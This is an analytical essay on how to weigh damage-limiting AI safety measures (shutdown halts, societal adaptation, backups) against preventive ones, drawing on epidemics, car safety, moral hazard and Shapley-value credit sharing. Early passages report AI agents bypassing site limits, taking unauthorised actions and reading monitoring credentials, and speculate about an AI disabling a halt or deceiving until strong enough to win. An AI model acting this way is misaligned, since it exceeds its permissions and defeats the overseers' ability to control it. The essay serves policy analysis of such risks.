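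However, a response has at least three stages: noticing the problem, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. The 35 seconds cover only the last. In June, staff had an alert and decided not to stop the evaluation, so a faster way of stopping it would have made no difference. It also wouldn't have helped with Anthropic's January incident, because nobody knew there was anything to stop.

A new time limit on decisions seems more important. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI now halts a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The process no longer keeps running by default when staff are unsure or don't respond. Under this rule, an alert like the one in June should stop the evaluation, because the activity was real even though staff thought it harmless. However, staff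 could still wrongly dismiss such an alert as false.

Under the two limits, a halt would come about 31 minutes after an alert. Harm that doubled every hour would grow by about 41% in the 30 minutes allowed for checking and by less than 1% in the 35 seconds after that. At that rate, cutting the checking time to 10 minutes would prevent far more harm than making the halt instantaneous. But it would also give staff less time to recognise false alarms, and eWeek already describes the overhead of the new controls as substantial.

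The halt has limits even when everyone acts promptly. It covers OpenAI's research infrastructure, so it couldn't stop a stolen copy of a model running on someone else's computers. It also can't recall files an agent has already copied. An AI system might also try to disable the halt. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read in July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic instead cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. If the counted event is a model reaching an outside system, this measure is preventive, while OpenAI's halt mostly limits damage. Both could be preventive if the counted event is an AI disaster that kills a million people, because either might end an incident before it got that far.

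Cutting off internet access protects only the evaluations that run without it. Some tests need the internet, and most customers want AI agents that can use it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Halting the model quickly could help in a case like that.

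So far, the companies have reported faster procedures but not measured reductions in harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, includes incident response and disclosure alongside testing and monitoring in the company's overall approach. Developers could learn more from unannounced drills in which a test team stages a harmless incident and times the response from the first suspicious action to the halt. An analyst could put that time into the formula above, but would still have to guess how fast the harm grows.

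### Adapting society to AI

Companies can't contain a model that somebody else has built, stolen or modified. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to set out what the rest of society could do about such models. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread.

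Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of five steps. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Measures aimed at the first two steps change AI systems or restrict access to them. Adaptation covers the other three, with measures they call avoidance, defence and remedy, respectively. The table applies these three measures to a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

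| Type of measure | Examples | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers | The chance that the group attacks |
| Defence | Finding and fixing software flaws, sharing warnings | The chance that the attack succeeds, and how much it disables |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid | The deaths and losses that follow a blackout |

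If the counted event is a successful attack, avoidance helps prevent it, remedy limits the damage, and defence can do either. A government that spent $1 billion on "resilience" could therefore be paying mostly for prevention. An analyst scoring that spending would have to split it according to what each measure does.

Some measures make a disaster both smaller and rarer. Bernardi and colleagues borrow a distinction from military strategy between deterrence by denial, which makes an attack harder to carry out, and deterrence by punishment, which makes the consequences worse for the attacker. A remedy might also deter attacks. If hospitals could restore their computers from backups within hours, criminals would have less hope of a ransom and might not attack them. The backups would then deserve some credit for prevention, unless the criminals attacked somebody else instead. Protection can also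 encourage people to take more risks, which would reduce that credit.

Bernardi and colleagues count compensation as a remedy, and suggest that a worker who loses a job to AI could end up better off financially if the payment were large enough. Counting compensation is reasonable if we measure harm by how the victims fare. But compensation moves money between people, so it wouldn't lower society's total economic loss, and it can't reverse any of the million deaths in the running example. An analyst should check which kind of harm a remedy reduces before recording it as a reduction in severity.

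The case for adaptation starts with the difficulty of controlling AI at its source. Training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year, so more people can do it. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of that. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from other models. Restrictions also block good uses, since the virology that might help a terrorist also helps students and doctors. By contrast, a hospital's backup generator helps whichever model caused the blackout, and installing it doesn't require anyone to give up a useful AI system.

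The most advanced systems appear before costs fall enough for ordinary attackers to get anything equally capable, so defenders could use them to find and repair software flaws first. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which a company makes a system available gradually. They note that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and a delay helps only if people use it.

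One definition of resilience is society's capacity to keep adapting by repeatedly identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they work. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which includes withstanding harm and recovering from it. It is also hard to score, because a new agency that is good at spotting risks prevents no harm until someone acts on its advice.

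Bernardi and colleagues explicitly make no claims about the merits of the measures they list, so their framework is useful for finding options but isn't evidence that any of them would work. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language account by one of the paper's authors, cites a historical success, the fall in road deaths that began around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing.

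This shows that people can make a spreading technology much less deadly without restricting who may own it, but not how much of the improvement came from limiting damage. Seat belts, airbags and crumple zones made crashes less deadly, campaigns against drink-driving made them rarer, and speed limits probably did both. To separate the effects, we would need to know how much the number of crashes and the deaths per crash each changed.

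### Measured reductions in harm

Medicine and cybersecurity have better evidence about particular damage-limiting measures. None of it comes from an AI disaster, but some of it concerns the kinds of harm AI might cause, such as epidemics and attacks on hospital computers.

In 2007, Richard Hatchett, Carter Mecher and Marc Lipsitch studied whether faster responses reduced deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic. They compared 17 American cities that had closed schools, churches and theatres at different stages of their epidemics. Cities that took several such steps early had peak death rates about 50% lower than cities that didn't. Their total deaths were only about 20% lower, and that difference was less certain statistically.

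Philadelphia and St. Louis show why early restrictions can reduce peak deaths more than total deaths. Philadelphia acted 16 days after its first reported civilian cases, and St. Louis acted after two. The researchers estimated that an epidemic could double three to five times in the extra two weeks, making it 8 to 32 times as large. Philadelphia's worst week was about eight times as deadly as St. Louis's, relative to population, but its excess death rate over the whole autumn was only about twice as high. Few cities kept their restrictions for more than six weeks, and people who had escaped infection could still catch the virus once restrictions ended.

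A simple doubling model would therefore have overestimated the lives saved by acting early. St. Louis's toll was roughly half of Philadelphia's, the same reduction S would produce, but two cities chosen for their contrast are weak evidence of a general effect. Even the comparison of 17 cities can't rule out other explanations. For instance, the virus reached some cities later, which gave their officials more warning.

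Random assignment avoids this problem. In 2020, the British RECOVERY trial randomly assigned 2,104 hospital patients with COVID-19 to receive dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, and 4,321 to receive usual care. Among patients on ventilators, 29% of those given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 41% of those given usual care. The drug did not help patients who needed no extra oxygen. Because the patients were already infected, the drug could only limit the harm from the disease.

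The trial also shows how much the size of an effect depends on whom we count. After adjustment for age, dexamethasone lowered the death rate by about a third among patients on ventilators but by only about a sixth among all patients in the trial. It would have lowered total deaths from the pandemic by less than a sixth, because many people died without reaching a hospital or before the results came out. An analyst who entered "a third" as the reduction in severity for a whole epidemic would greatly overstate the drug's effect.

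Vaccines had a larger effect. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccination had prevented 19.8 million deaths in 185 countries in its first year, or about 63% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. The estimate comes from a mathematical model rather than a trial, and vaccination began about a year after the virus appeared. The estimate suggests that a measure could more than halve the deaths from a global epidemic once it is available, but the deaths before then would lower its score.

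The evidence from cybersecurity is weaker. In early 2024, the security company Sophos surveyed nearly 3,000 organisations hit by ransomware in the previous year. The median recovery cost was $3 million for those whose backups the attackers had compromised and $375,000 for those whose backups had survived. If surviving backups caused the whole difference, they would reduce the damage by almost 90%.

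Intact backups probably don't explain all of the difference in cost. A well-run company may be more likely both to protect its backups and to recover quickly for other reasons, while an attacker skilled enough to reach the backups may also do more damage elsewhere. The organisations reported their own costs, and Sophos sells security products. The survey also found that attackers tried to compromise the backups in 94% of cases and succeeded in 57% of those attempts, so having backups is worth much less than having backups that survive an attack.

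We can say with some confidence that medical treatment, vaccination and early restrictions can save a substantial share of the people a natural epidemic would otherwise kill. We are less sure how well they would work against a pathogen designed with AI to evade them. For such a pathogen, the estimates for S should probably be lower and their range wider.

### Expert arguments and plans

For AI disasters themselves, we have mostly expert judgement. The specialists surveyed by Saeri and colleagues expected practical efforts to reduce the severity of every risk they rated, but they weren't asked which efforts would work. Founders Pledge argues that stronger defences raise the capability an AI needs for a takeover, but this is also a judgement about systems nobody has tested.

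Jackson (2026) makes an economic case for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because nobody can foresee every way failures will interact. Jackson expects companies to put AI agents into many such systems, so he thinks we should plan for frequent AI accidents even if developers try hard to prevent them.

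These accidents would reduce the benefits of AI, so Jackson argues that a country which develops advanced AI later, but manages its risks better, could overtake one that gets there first. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that advanced AI is worth $100 billion a year to any country that has it. Country A gets it three years before Country B, but loses $40 billion a year to accidents, misuse and disruption. Country B is more resilient and loses only $20 billion a year. Once B has advanced AI too, the totals t years after A got it are $60t billion for A and $80(t − 3) billion for B, so B catches up 12 years after A's start.

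Jackson claims that even a modest advantage in resilience could be enough. Whether it is enough depends on the size of the head start and how long the advantage lasts. If B lost $35 billion a year instead of $20 billion, it would take 39 years to catch up, and few AI forecasts are reliable that far ahead. Jackson's four scenarios are hypothetical, assume large benefits and vary only the risks. They are a good reason to include damage in national AI strategies, but they don't show how much damage any particular programme would prevent.

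By his argument, companies have a financial reason to limit the damage from AI accidents, whereas nuclear reactor owners had little financial reason to install filters. A company that recovers quickly from its own AI accidents keeps more of its profits. But it has less reason to pay for protecting strangers, who would be most of the victims of a very large disaster. We might therefore expect companies to invest in backups for their own computers and leave vaccine stockpiles to governments.

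On December 3, 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a resilience agenda for critical infrastructure. Pendleton and colleagues are mainly concerned with timing. American utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They expect the same pattern with AI unless operators build in resilience now, before changes become too difficult and expensive.

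They also point out that power grids increasingly rely on AI, while AI relies on data centres that need power, water and telecommunications. As AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails. A score based on an estimate of how quickly a utility could recover may therefore go out of date. A plan to run the grid by hand might work well today but fail in ten years, after the people who knew how to do it have left.

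The British government has taken a similar position in general terms. Kanishka Narayan, its AI minister, told the Labour Party conference in September 2026 that countries must "harden and build" their defences, and that testing AI systems is "good but clearly insufficient". Ahmed (2026) reported in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* that Narayan is most concerned about cybersecurity, followed by biological and chemical risks and models that exceed their instructions. He was more sceptical about extinction. He hopes to bring countries together on shared principles during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

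Hardening could mean keeping attackers out, as a stronger password system does, or limiting the damage once they get in, as a spare water pump does. The government would need to name the measures before anyone could estimate how many lives or how much money they would save.

In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced an initial commitment of $25 billion across health and AI resilience. We can't infer from the amount how much harm the money will prevent, but some of it could pay for finding out. If a funder could afford new backup systems for only half of a group of hospitals in the first year, it could choose that half at random and then have all the hospitals rehearse recovering from the same simulated attack. The difference in recovery times would measure the backups' effect in the rehearsal, and an analyst could use it to estimate how much damage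 they would prevent in a real attack.

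## Can limiting damage make disasters more likely, or the reverse?

We have assumed so far that Measure S leaves the annual chance of disaster at 2%, but that chance depends partly on how people behave once they know S is there. A rehearsal could show how much faster hospitals recover with better backups, but not whether their staff would grow careless about passwords once they had them. Such carelessness would be an example of moral hazard, the economists' term for taking less care to avoid a loss when something protects you from its consequences. Risk compensation is the broader habit of using a system more dangerously once it becomes safer, as when a driver with better brakes goes faster.

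### How much extra risk cancels the benefit

S cuts the expected loss from 20,000 deaths a year to 10,000 if the chance of disaster stays at 2%. If people relax and the chance rises to 3%, the expected loss is 15,000 and half the benefit is lost. At 4% it is 20,000 again, so a measure that halves severity no longer reduces the expected loss once it doubles the chance of disaster.

For other measures, let s be the share of the harm that the measure prevents and m the number by which it multiplies the chance of disaster. The measure lowers the expected loss as long as

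m < 1 / (1 − s)

| Share of victims saved | Rise in the chance of disaster that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |
| 90% | 900% |

A small rise in the chance of disaster can cancel the benefit of a weak measure. If S saved only a tenth of the victims, a rise from 2% to just over 2.2% would make it harmful on balance.

The break-even point also depends on how the analyst scores harm. An analyst who scores a disaster by the square of its death toll would accept S until it quadrupled the chance of disaster. If the analyst reports only the probability of at least 100,000 deaths, any rise in that probability would count against S, and S would get no credit for making the disaster smaller.

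### Evidence from roads and racetracks

The best-known claim about risk compensation comes from the economist Sam Peltzman. In the mid to late 1960s, the American government required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, stronger windshields, steering columns that absorb energy and dual braking systems. All but the brakes limit the damage from a crash. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts that engineering studies implied road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices, but Peltzman estimated in 1975 that the rules hadn't reduced deaths at all. He concluded that drivers had responded by taking more risks, and that extra deaths among pedestrians and others outside the cars had offset the lives saved inside them. If the devices made each crash a sixth less deadly, 20% more crashes, which is not an outlandish increase, would cancel the benefit.

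Most later tests found a smaller response. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to several studies in which belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but the direct effect of the devices appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no extra risk-taking. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on seat belt use from every American jurisdiction and found that belts saved lives, though significantly fewer than the government had estimated. They found no significant support for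 the idea that belts make people drive carelessly.

Peltzman has since called his study "a primitive piece of work" in the Chicago Booth interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He still thinks that some offsetting response is inevitable and that the dispute is about its size. That seems right. Based on the road evidence, an analyst should probably reduce the credit given to a damage-limiting measure, but not to zero.

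Racing drivers seem to respond much more. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimated that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The estimated response was larger when the analysis considered only changes in the chance that an accident would be fatal. This is a concern for damage limitation, because it also works by making accidents less deadly.

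*Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) offers an explanation for why people respond to some safety improvements by taking more risk than they do with others. They have more reason to take extra risk when danger was the main thing restraining them. A racing driver who goes slightly faster is much more likely to win, so fear of a crash is the main reason to hold back. An ordinary driver who speeds only gets home a few minutes earlier, and so has less reason to drive faster when driving becomes safer.

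### Would AI developers take more risk?

Trammell works this out for an AI company that chooses how capable a system to deploy. Let C be the system's capability, S the amount of safety work (not Measure S) and k the value the company places on a world without the system, compared with a catastrophe worth zero. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), the company's expected payoff is

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

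The company's payoff is highest when its capability, C, equals S − k, as long as S, the amount of safety work, is greater than k. If k is 1, then with 1 unit of safety work the company deploys nothing and the chance of survival is 100%. With 2 units it chooses a capability of 1, and survival falls to 61%. With 4 units it chooses 3, and survival falls to 47%. Each improvement in safety makes a catastrophe more likely because the company adds enough capability to more than cancel the benefit.

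The result changes if capability has a ceiling. If the company has no use for capability above 3, then 8 units of safety work raise survival from 47% to 69%, and 30 units raise it to 90%. Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. Nobody would fly if planes crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early improvements led to more crashes by making flying popular. Later improvements made each flight far safer, and passengers had little to gain from flying recklessly.

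The model concerns preventive work, so moral hazard isn't unique to damage limitation. The model is deliberately simple, and Trammell says he doesn't know whether the effect is large for AI. A commenter on his essay argues that developers weren't holding back much, in which case they had little restraint to relax. Trammell mostly agreed about 2024 but expected this to change as systems became more dangerous. Developers have since accepted some restraints. For example, Anthropic decided to cut off web access for internal evaluations after the 2026 incidents. Better containment could give developers a reason to lift such restraints.

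We know of no study that measures whether AI developers relax prevention when containment improves. Trammell asked readers for such estimates. His own example is that training with human feedback makes chatbots more reliable, which may make companies comfortable releasing more capable ones, but this is only suggestive.

Research on AI races gives indirect evidence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race indefinitely if the risk of a shared disaster is low, but not if it is high. If containment made a disaster seem less frightening, it might lead firms to race indefinitely when they otherwise would not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points to a different motive. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind drove unsafe choices.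 If real companies behave the same way, their position in the race may affect their caution more than a new shutdown system does.

Moral hazard also depends on who would suffer the harm. A seat belt protects the driver who decides how fast to go, but a vaccine stockpile mostly protects strangers. A company that already ignored the risk to strangers has no new reason to take chances once the government buys a stockpile. The stockpile might change the behaviour of people who care about the public, such as a regulator deciding whether to allow a release. Backups for a company's own computers are more like seat belts, so we should expect more moral hazard there.

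One safeguard is to hold prevention fixed. A regulator could require the same tests before release whether or not a company has good containment. Trammell similarly suggests combining safety work with a cap on capabilities.

### The argument that postponing failure makes it worse

Moral hazard might make disasters more frequent when we make them smaller. Three philosophers have argued for the reverse problem, that making disasters less frequent could make them larger. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) begins with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so anyone who gives it to her may turn a few broken bones into a death. The argument about AI has four premises:

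1. **Certain failure.** An AI safety failure will happen. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting an event as a failure if it is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison.** We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures, because they postpone the failure while AI keeps improving.
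4. **Common decency.** We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle, in which reasonable-looking premises lead to the highly implausible conclusion that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. They don't extend it to safety in general, since sterilising a scalpel, for instance, doesn't help it become more dangerous.

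We can put numbers on the argument. Suppose a failure this year would kill 10,000 people, and the toll would be 20% higher for each year that it came later. If the chance of failure in any year is h, the expected toll of the first failure is

10,000 × h / (1 − 1.2 × (1 − h))

as long as h is above one sixth. With h at 50%, the first failure comes in the second year on average, and its expected toll is 12,500. A preventive measure that cuts h to 25% doubles the average wait to four years, and the expected toll rises to 25,000.

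But these figures include only the first failure. If AI development continued after a failure, with the same chance of another each year, the expected deaths over ten years would be about 130,000 with h at 50% and about 65,000 with h at 25%, so the preventive measure would halve the harm after all. The argument therefore depends on the first failure stopping or greatly slowing AI development. It is plausible that a serious injury would do this to a climber, but much less certain that a failure would do it to an industry.

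Cappelen and colleagues consider three ways to resist their conclusion. **Optimism** denies that failure is certain. Making failures rarer isn't enough, since that is just what postpones them. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, and they see three obstacles:

- Bottlenecking: every safety measure relies at some point on fallible people, rules or equipment, which limits how reliable it can be.
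- The perfection barrier: safety gets disproportionately harder as it approaches perfection, like hitting an ever smaller bullseye, while causing damage needs no precision.
- Equilibrium fluctuation: even if AI improves our defences as fast as it increases the danger, the balance will sometimes tip the wrong way, and a later lapse will do more harm.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can keep an extremely powerful AI safe forever. They don't make failure certain over any particular period, and a long delay would itself benefit everyone who lived through it.

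Cappelen and colleagues call damage limitation **mitigation**. The idea is that failures will happen but later ones need not be worse, just as a net under the cliff would make a high fall survivable. They argue that mitigation faces the same three obstacles. They think perfection is even harder here, because damage is much easier to cause than to undo, and nobody can bring back the dead.

This seems to misdescribe most damage-limiting measures. A fire door, for example, keeps a fire out of the next room but doesn't restore the burnt one. A measure also doesn't have to be perfect to earn credit. If S halved every toll in the numerical example without changing when failures happened, the expected toll of the first failure would fall from 12,500 to 6,250. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral for someone an AI is about to infect, can be valuable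 unless it encourages faster development of powerful AI. They doubt only that it can do much about a final catastrophe.

Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that mitigation could make matters worse by changing the timing of failures. It might delay them, but if tolls grew by 20% a year, S would have to postpone the first failure by about 3.8 years before it did more harm than good. If tolls doubled every year, one year would be enough. Mitigation might also spread failures out in time. Suppose a failure in year 1 would kill 10,000 people and the toll doubled each year. A failure in year 5 would kill 160,000, whereas an even chance of failure in year 1 or year 9 would kill 1,285,000 on average. The arithmetic is right, but they don't explain why a shutdown system or a stockpile would spread failures out.

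**Holism** is the objection that a measure shouldn't be judged by the first failure alone. One version is that a more serious first failure might teach us more. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one failure more serious, they will do the same to the next, and that institutions may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. Another version is that the benefits of advanced AI might outweigh even a catastrophe, but Cappelen and colleagues consider this too speculative to rely on.

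The most damaging form of the objection uses Cappelen and colleagues' own example. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first disaster larger, because the town is then the first place destroyed, yet you should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that with AI the later disasters aren't certain, and an early one might help prevent them. This is possible, but if the town's fate were the only uncertainty, losing the village would save lives on average only if it cut the chance of losing the town by more than 6.7 percentage points.

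Direct replies to the paper are mostly informal. One reader on the forum LessWrong objected that it overlooks a halt to development, the measure many safety advocates most want. A halt would keep the climber near the ground, so the comparison premise would be false. Cappelen and colleagues do mention bans as a possible consequence of their argument, so they and the reader may disagree less about policy than the paper's title suggests.

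### Small failures as warnings

Journal replies have focused on a related claim, that accidents can lead to better prevention. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) describe four ways humanity might survive advanced AI, including a worldwide ban on building dangerous systems. They argue that supporters of a ban should use AI accidents to win it. If accidents do have this effect, preventing small ones could remove the warnings that would have led people to prevent a large one.

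Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, find the idea appealing but doubt that it is ethical to let people come to harm for a ban that may never happen. They also doubt that it would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a huge one might come too late. A deceptive AI might behave well until it was strong enough to win, so there might be no warning. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense, only putting more effort into getting policy adopted after an accident.

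Damage-limiting measures have an advantage here because they reduce the number of victims without removing the incidents, but they can still weaken the warning an incident gives. Suppose an incident kills 1,000 people, and the alarm it causes cuts the chance of a later million-death disaster from 2% to 1%. The expected total is 11,000 deaths. With good containment, the incident kills only 10 people, but there is an even chance that nobody acts on it, so the later risk averages 1.5% and the expected total rises to 15,010. If investigators report the small incident so well that people respond just as strongly, the total is 10,010, so in this example containment does harm only if it weakens the response.

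Protection can hide a problem, as it did with banks. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes how banks gradually held less cash in reserve. Any bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the shortages didn't cause failures that might have led to stricter rules. The system looked sound until it reached a tipping point. After the financial crisis, central banks made more use of stress tests, which can give warning without an accident by estimating how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh calls for similar ways to measure society's vulnerability to AI.

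*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly argues that hazardous industries stay safe by preserving ways to report errors, learn from them and recover, rather than by eliminating mistakes. A smaller disaster also leaves more people and institutions able to learn from it. An AI developer could log every activation of its shutdown system and send the record to an outside investigator, even when nobody was hurt. The log would also help test for moral hazard. If the system had to stop agents more and more often for the same amount of work, the developer might be relying on it instead of prevention, although more capable agents could produce the same pattern.

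## How should credit be shared when measures are combined or may fail?

If a government buys both P and S, and neither changes how well the other works, there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that kills 500,000 people. The expected loss falls from 20,000 deaths a year to 5,000. Alone, P and S each prevent 10,000 expected deaths a year, but together they prevent only 15,000, because half of the deaths S would prevent alone are in disasters that P also prevents.

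If P removes a share *a* of the probability and S removes a share *b* of the harm, together they remove

a + b − ab

With both shares at 50%, the two measures together prevent 75% of the original loss. The overlap, ab, is smaller if either measure is weak. If S saved only a tenth of the victims, the overlap would be 5% of the original loss, or 1,000 deaths a year.

Adding separate credits can therefore give absurd results. Suppose one agency runs P and another runs S. Each can correctly report that its measure would save 10,000 lives a year on its own, but a minister who added the two figures would conclude that no risk remained.

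### The Shapley value

Whichever measure the minister counts first gets credit for 10,000 deaths averted, and the other gets 5,000. If the government bought both at once, the order is arbitrary. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains when several people cooperate, which also works for safety measures. An analyst lists every order in which the measures could arrive and averages how much each one adds across those orders. P adds 10,000 when it comes first and 5,000 when second, so its Shapley value is 7,500. S also gets 7,500, and the two credits add up to the 15,000 deaths that the package averts.

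Shapley proved that only this rule has all of the following properties:

- The credits add up to the total saving.
- Two measures that always add the same amount get the same credit.
- A measure that never adds anything gets none.
- If the savings come from separate sources, such as epidemics and cyberattacks, a measure's total credit is the sum of its credits for each.

The rule also works for measures that are useless alone. Suppose an alarm detects rogue AI agents and a halt system stops them. Neither saves anyone without the other, but together they prevent 10,000 expected deaths a year. Whichever is added second contributes all 10,000, and each is second in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 5,000.

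But a measure's Shapley value depends on what else is in the package. If the government adds a third measure that halves whatever expected loss remains, the three together save 17,500 and each gets about 5,833. P's credit therefore drops from 7,500, although P hasn't changed. The calculation also gets long, since forty proposals have more than a trillion combinations. Analysts can avoid most of the work by averaging each measure's contribution over a random sample of the orders in which the measures could be added.

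A funder deciding whether to buy S should usually ask what S would add to the measures that will exist anyway. If P is already in place, S would prevent another 5,000 expected deaths a year, worth $35 billion at the $7 million a life used earlier. The Shapley value of S would be $52.5 billion. If S cost $45 billion a year, a funder who relied on the Shapley value would buy it and spend $10 billion a year more than the benefit was worth.

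The Shapley value can be misleading even when neither measure exists yet. If P and S each cost $45 billion a year, buying both would have a net benefit of $15 billion, compared with $25 billion for either alone. Yet each measure costs less than its Shapley value, which seems to favor buying both. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing credit, or a bill, after someone has chosen the package by comparing total costs and benefits.

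A funder often doesn't know whether somebody else will pay for P. If the chance that somebody will is 80%, S should get 80% of 5,000 plus 20% of 10,000, or 6,000. If the chance is 50%, S should get 7,500, which is also its Shapley value.

### Discounting a measure that may fail

Suppose S works only 60% of the time, perhaps because staff sometimes press the shutdown button too late. The average disaster then kills

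60% × 500,000 + 40% × 1,000,000 = 700,000 people

With a 2% chance of disaster, the expected loss is 14,000 deaths a year. S now saves 6,000 instead of 10,000, so it keeps 60% of its credit.

Other scores penalise unreliability more heavily. At 60% reliability, the chance of 1,000,000 deaths is 40% of 2%, or 0.8%, whereas a reliable S would eliminate it. In the worst 1% of years, four out of five then have 1,000,000 deaths and the rest have 500,000, so the mean is 900,000. That is only 100,000 lower than without S, whereas a reliable S would lower the mean by 500,000. If S worked half the time or less, the years in which it failed would make up the whole worst 1%, and it would get no credit on this score.

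Analysts should keep reliability separate from severity if they want to calculate anything besides the expected loss. Treating S as a measure that always saves 30% of the victims would give the same 14,000 expected deaths, but it would rule out a disaster with 1,000,000 deaths and put the mean of the worst 1% of outcomes at 700,000.

Preventive measures also fail, and analysts should discount them in the same way. If P halved the chance of disaster in only 60% of years, the average chance would be 1.4% and the expected loss would again be 14,000. An analyst who discounted an untested shutdown system but assumed that untested refusal training always worked would bias the comparison toward prevention.

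### Importance measures

In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers work out accident frequencies from the failure rates of equipment and people. They have standard measures of how much a risk estimate depends on one fallible safeguard. Let R be the present risk, R(fails) the risk if the safeguard were certain to fail, and R(works) the risk if it never failed. The table applies three of the standard measures to S, with expected deaths as the risk.

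| Importance measure | Formula | S works 60% of the time | S works 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk achievement worth | R(fails) / R | 1.43 | 1.98 |
| Risk reduction worth | R / R(works) | 1.40 | 1.01 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | (R − R(works)) / R | 29% | 1% |

Risk achievement worth measures how many times larger the risk would be without the safeguard, which helps a manager decide what to protect and maintain. Risk reduction worth measures how much the risk would fall if the safeguard were perfect, and Fussell-Vesely importance expresses that reduction as a share of the present risk. As the safeguard gets more reliable, its risk achievement worth rises and the other two fall, because there is more to lose if it disappears and less to gain from improving it. An analyst who ranked safeguards by Fussell-Vesely importance alone might therefore conclude that an excellent shutdown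 system hardly mattered.

Many analysts calculate Fussell-Vesely importance as the share of risk from accidents in which the safeguard fails. For core damage, that usually equals the share of risk a perfect safeguard would remove. It doesn't for S, because disasters still kill 500,000 people when S works. Disasters in which S fails account for 8,000 of the 14,000 expected deaths (57%), but a perfect S would prevent only 4,000 (29%).

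The results also depend on what R measures. If R is core damage frequency, a containment has a risk achievement worth of 1 and a Fussell-Vesely importance of zero, just as filtered vents received no credit on the regulator's numerical screen.

Importance measures don't divide credit either. If a disaster can happen only when two safeguards both fail, each has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 100%. Ratios can also hide overlap. With P in place, the unreliable S averts 3,000 expected deaths a year instead of 6,000, but its risk achievement worth is still 1.43. A report that gives these ratios should therefore also give the number of expected deaths averted.

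### Credit for portable nuclear equipment

All these calculations need a reliability figure, and American nuclear analysts have argued for years over the one for portable backup equipment. After the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered every plant to prepare to cope indefinitely without its permanent power sources. Owners bought portable diesel generators and pumps under a strategy called FLEX. This equipment limits the damage if the event being counted is a blackout, but helps prevent the event if it is core damage. Owners wanted credit for the equipment in their risk models, partly because a lower risk estimate can allow a plant more time to repair other equipment.

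At first the credit was often zero. *Applying HRA to FLEX* (Xing, Kichline and colleagues, 2020) explains that the NRC's existing methods for estimating human error assumed that people couldn't reliably do jobs such as hauling a generator into place and connecting it. In 2015 the industry proposed a simple alternative, which assumed that staff would fail 10% of the time and that the equipment would fail 1% of the time if a plant kept a spare set.

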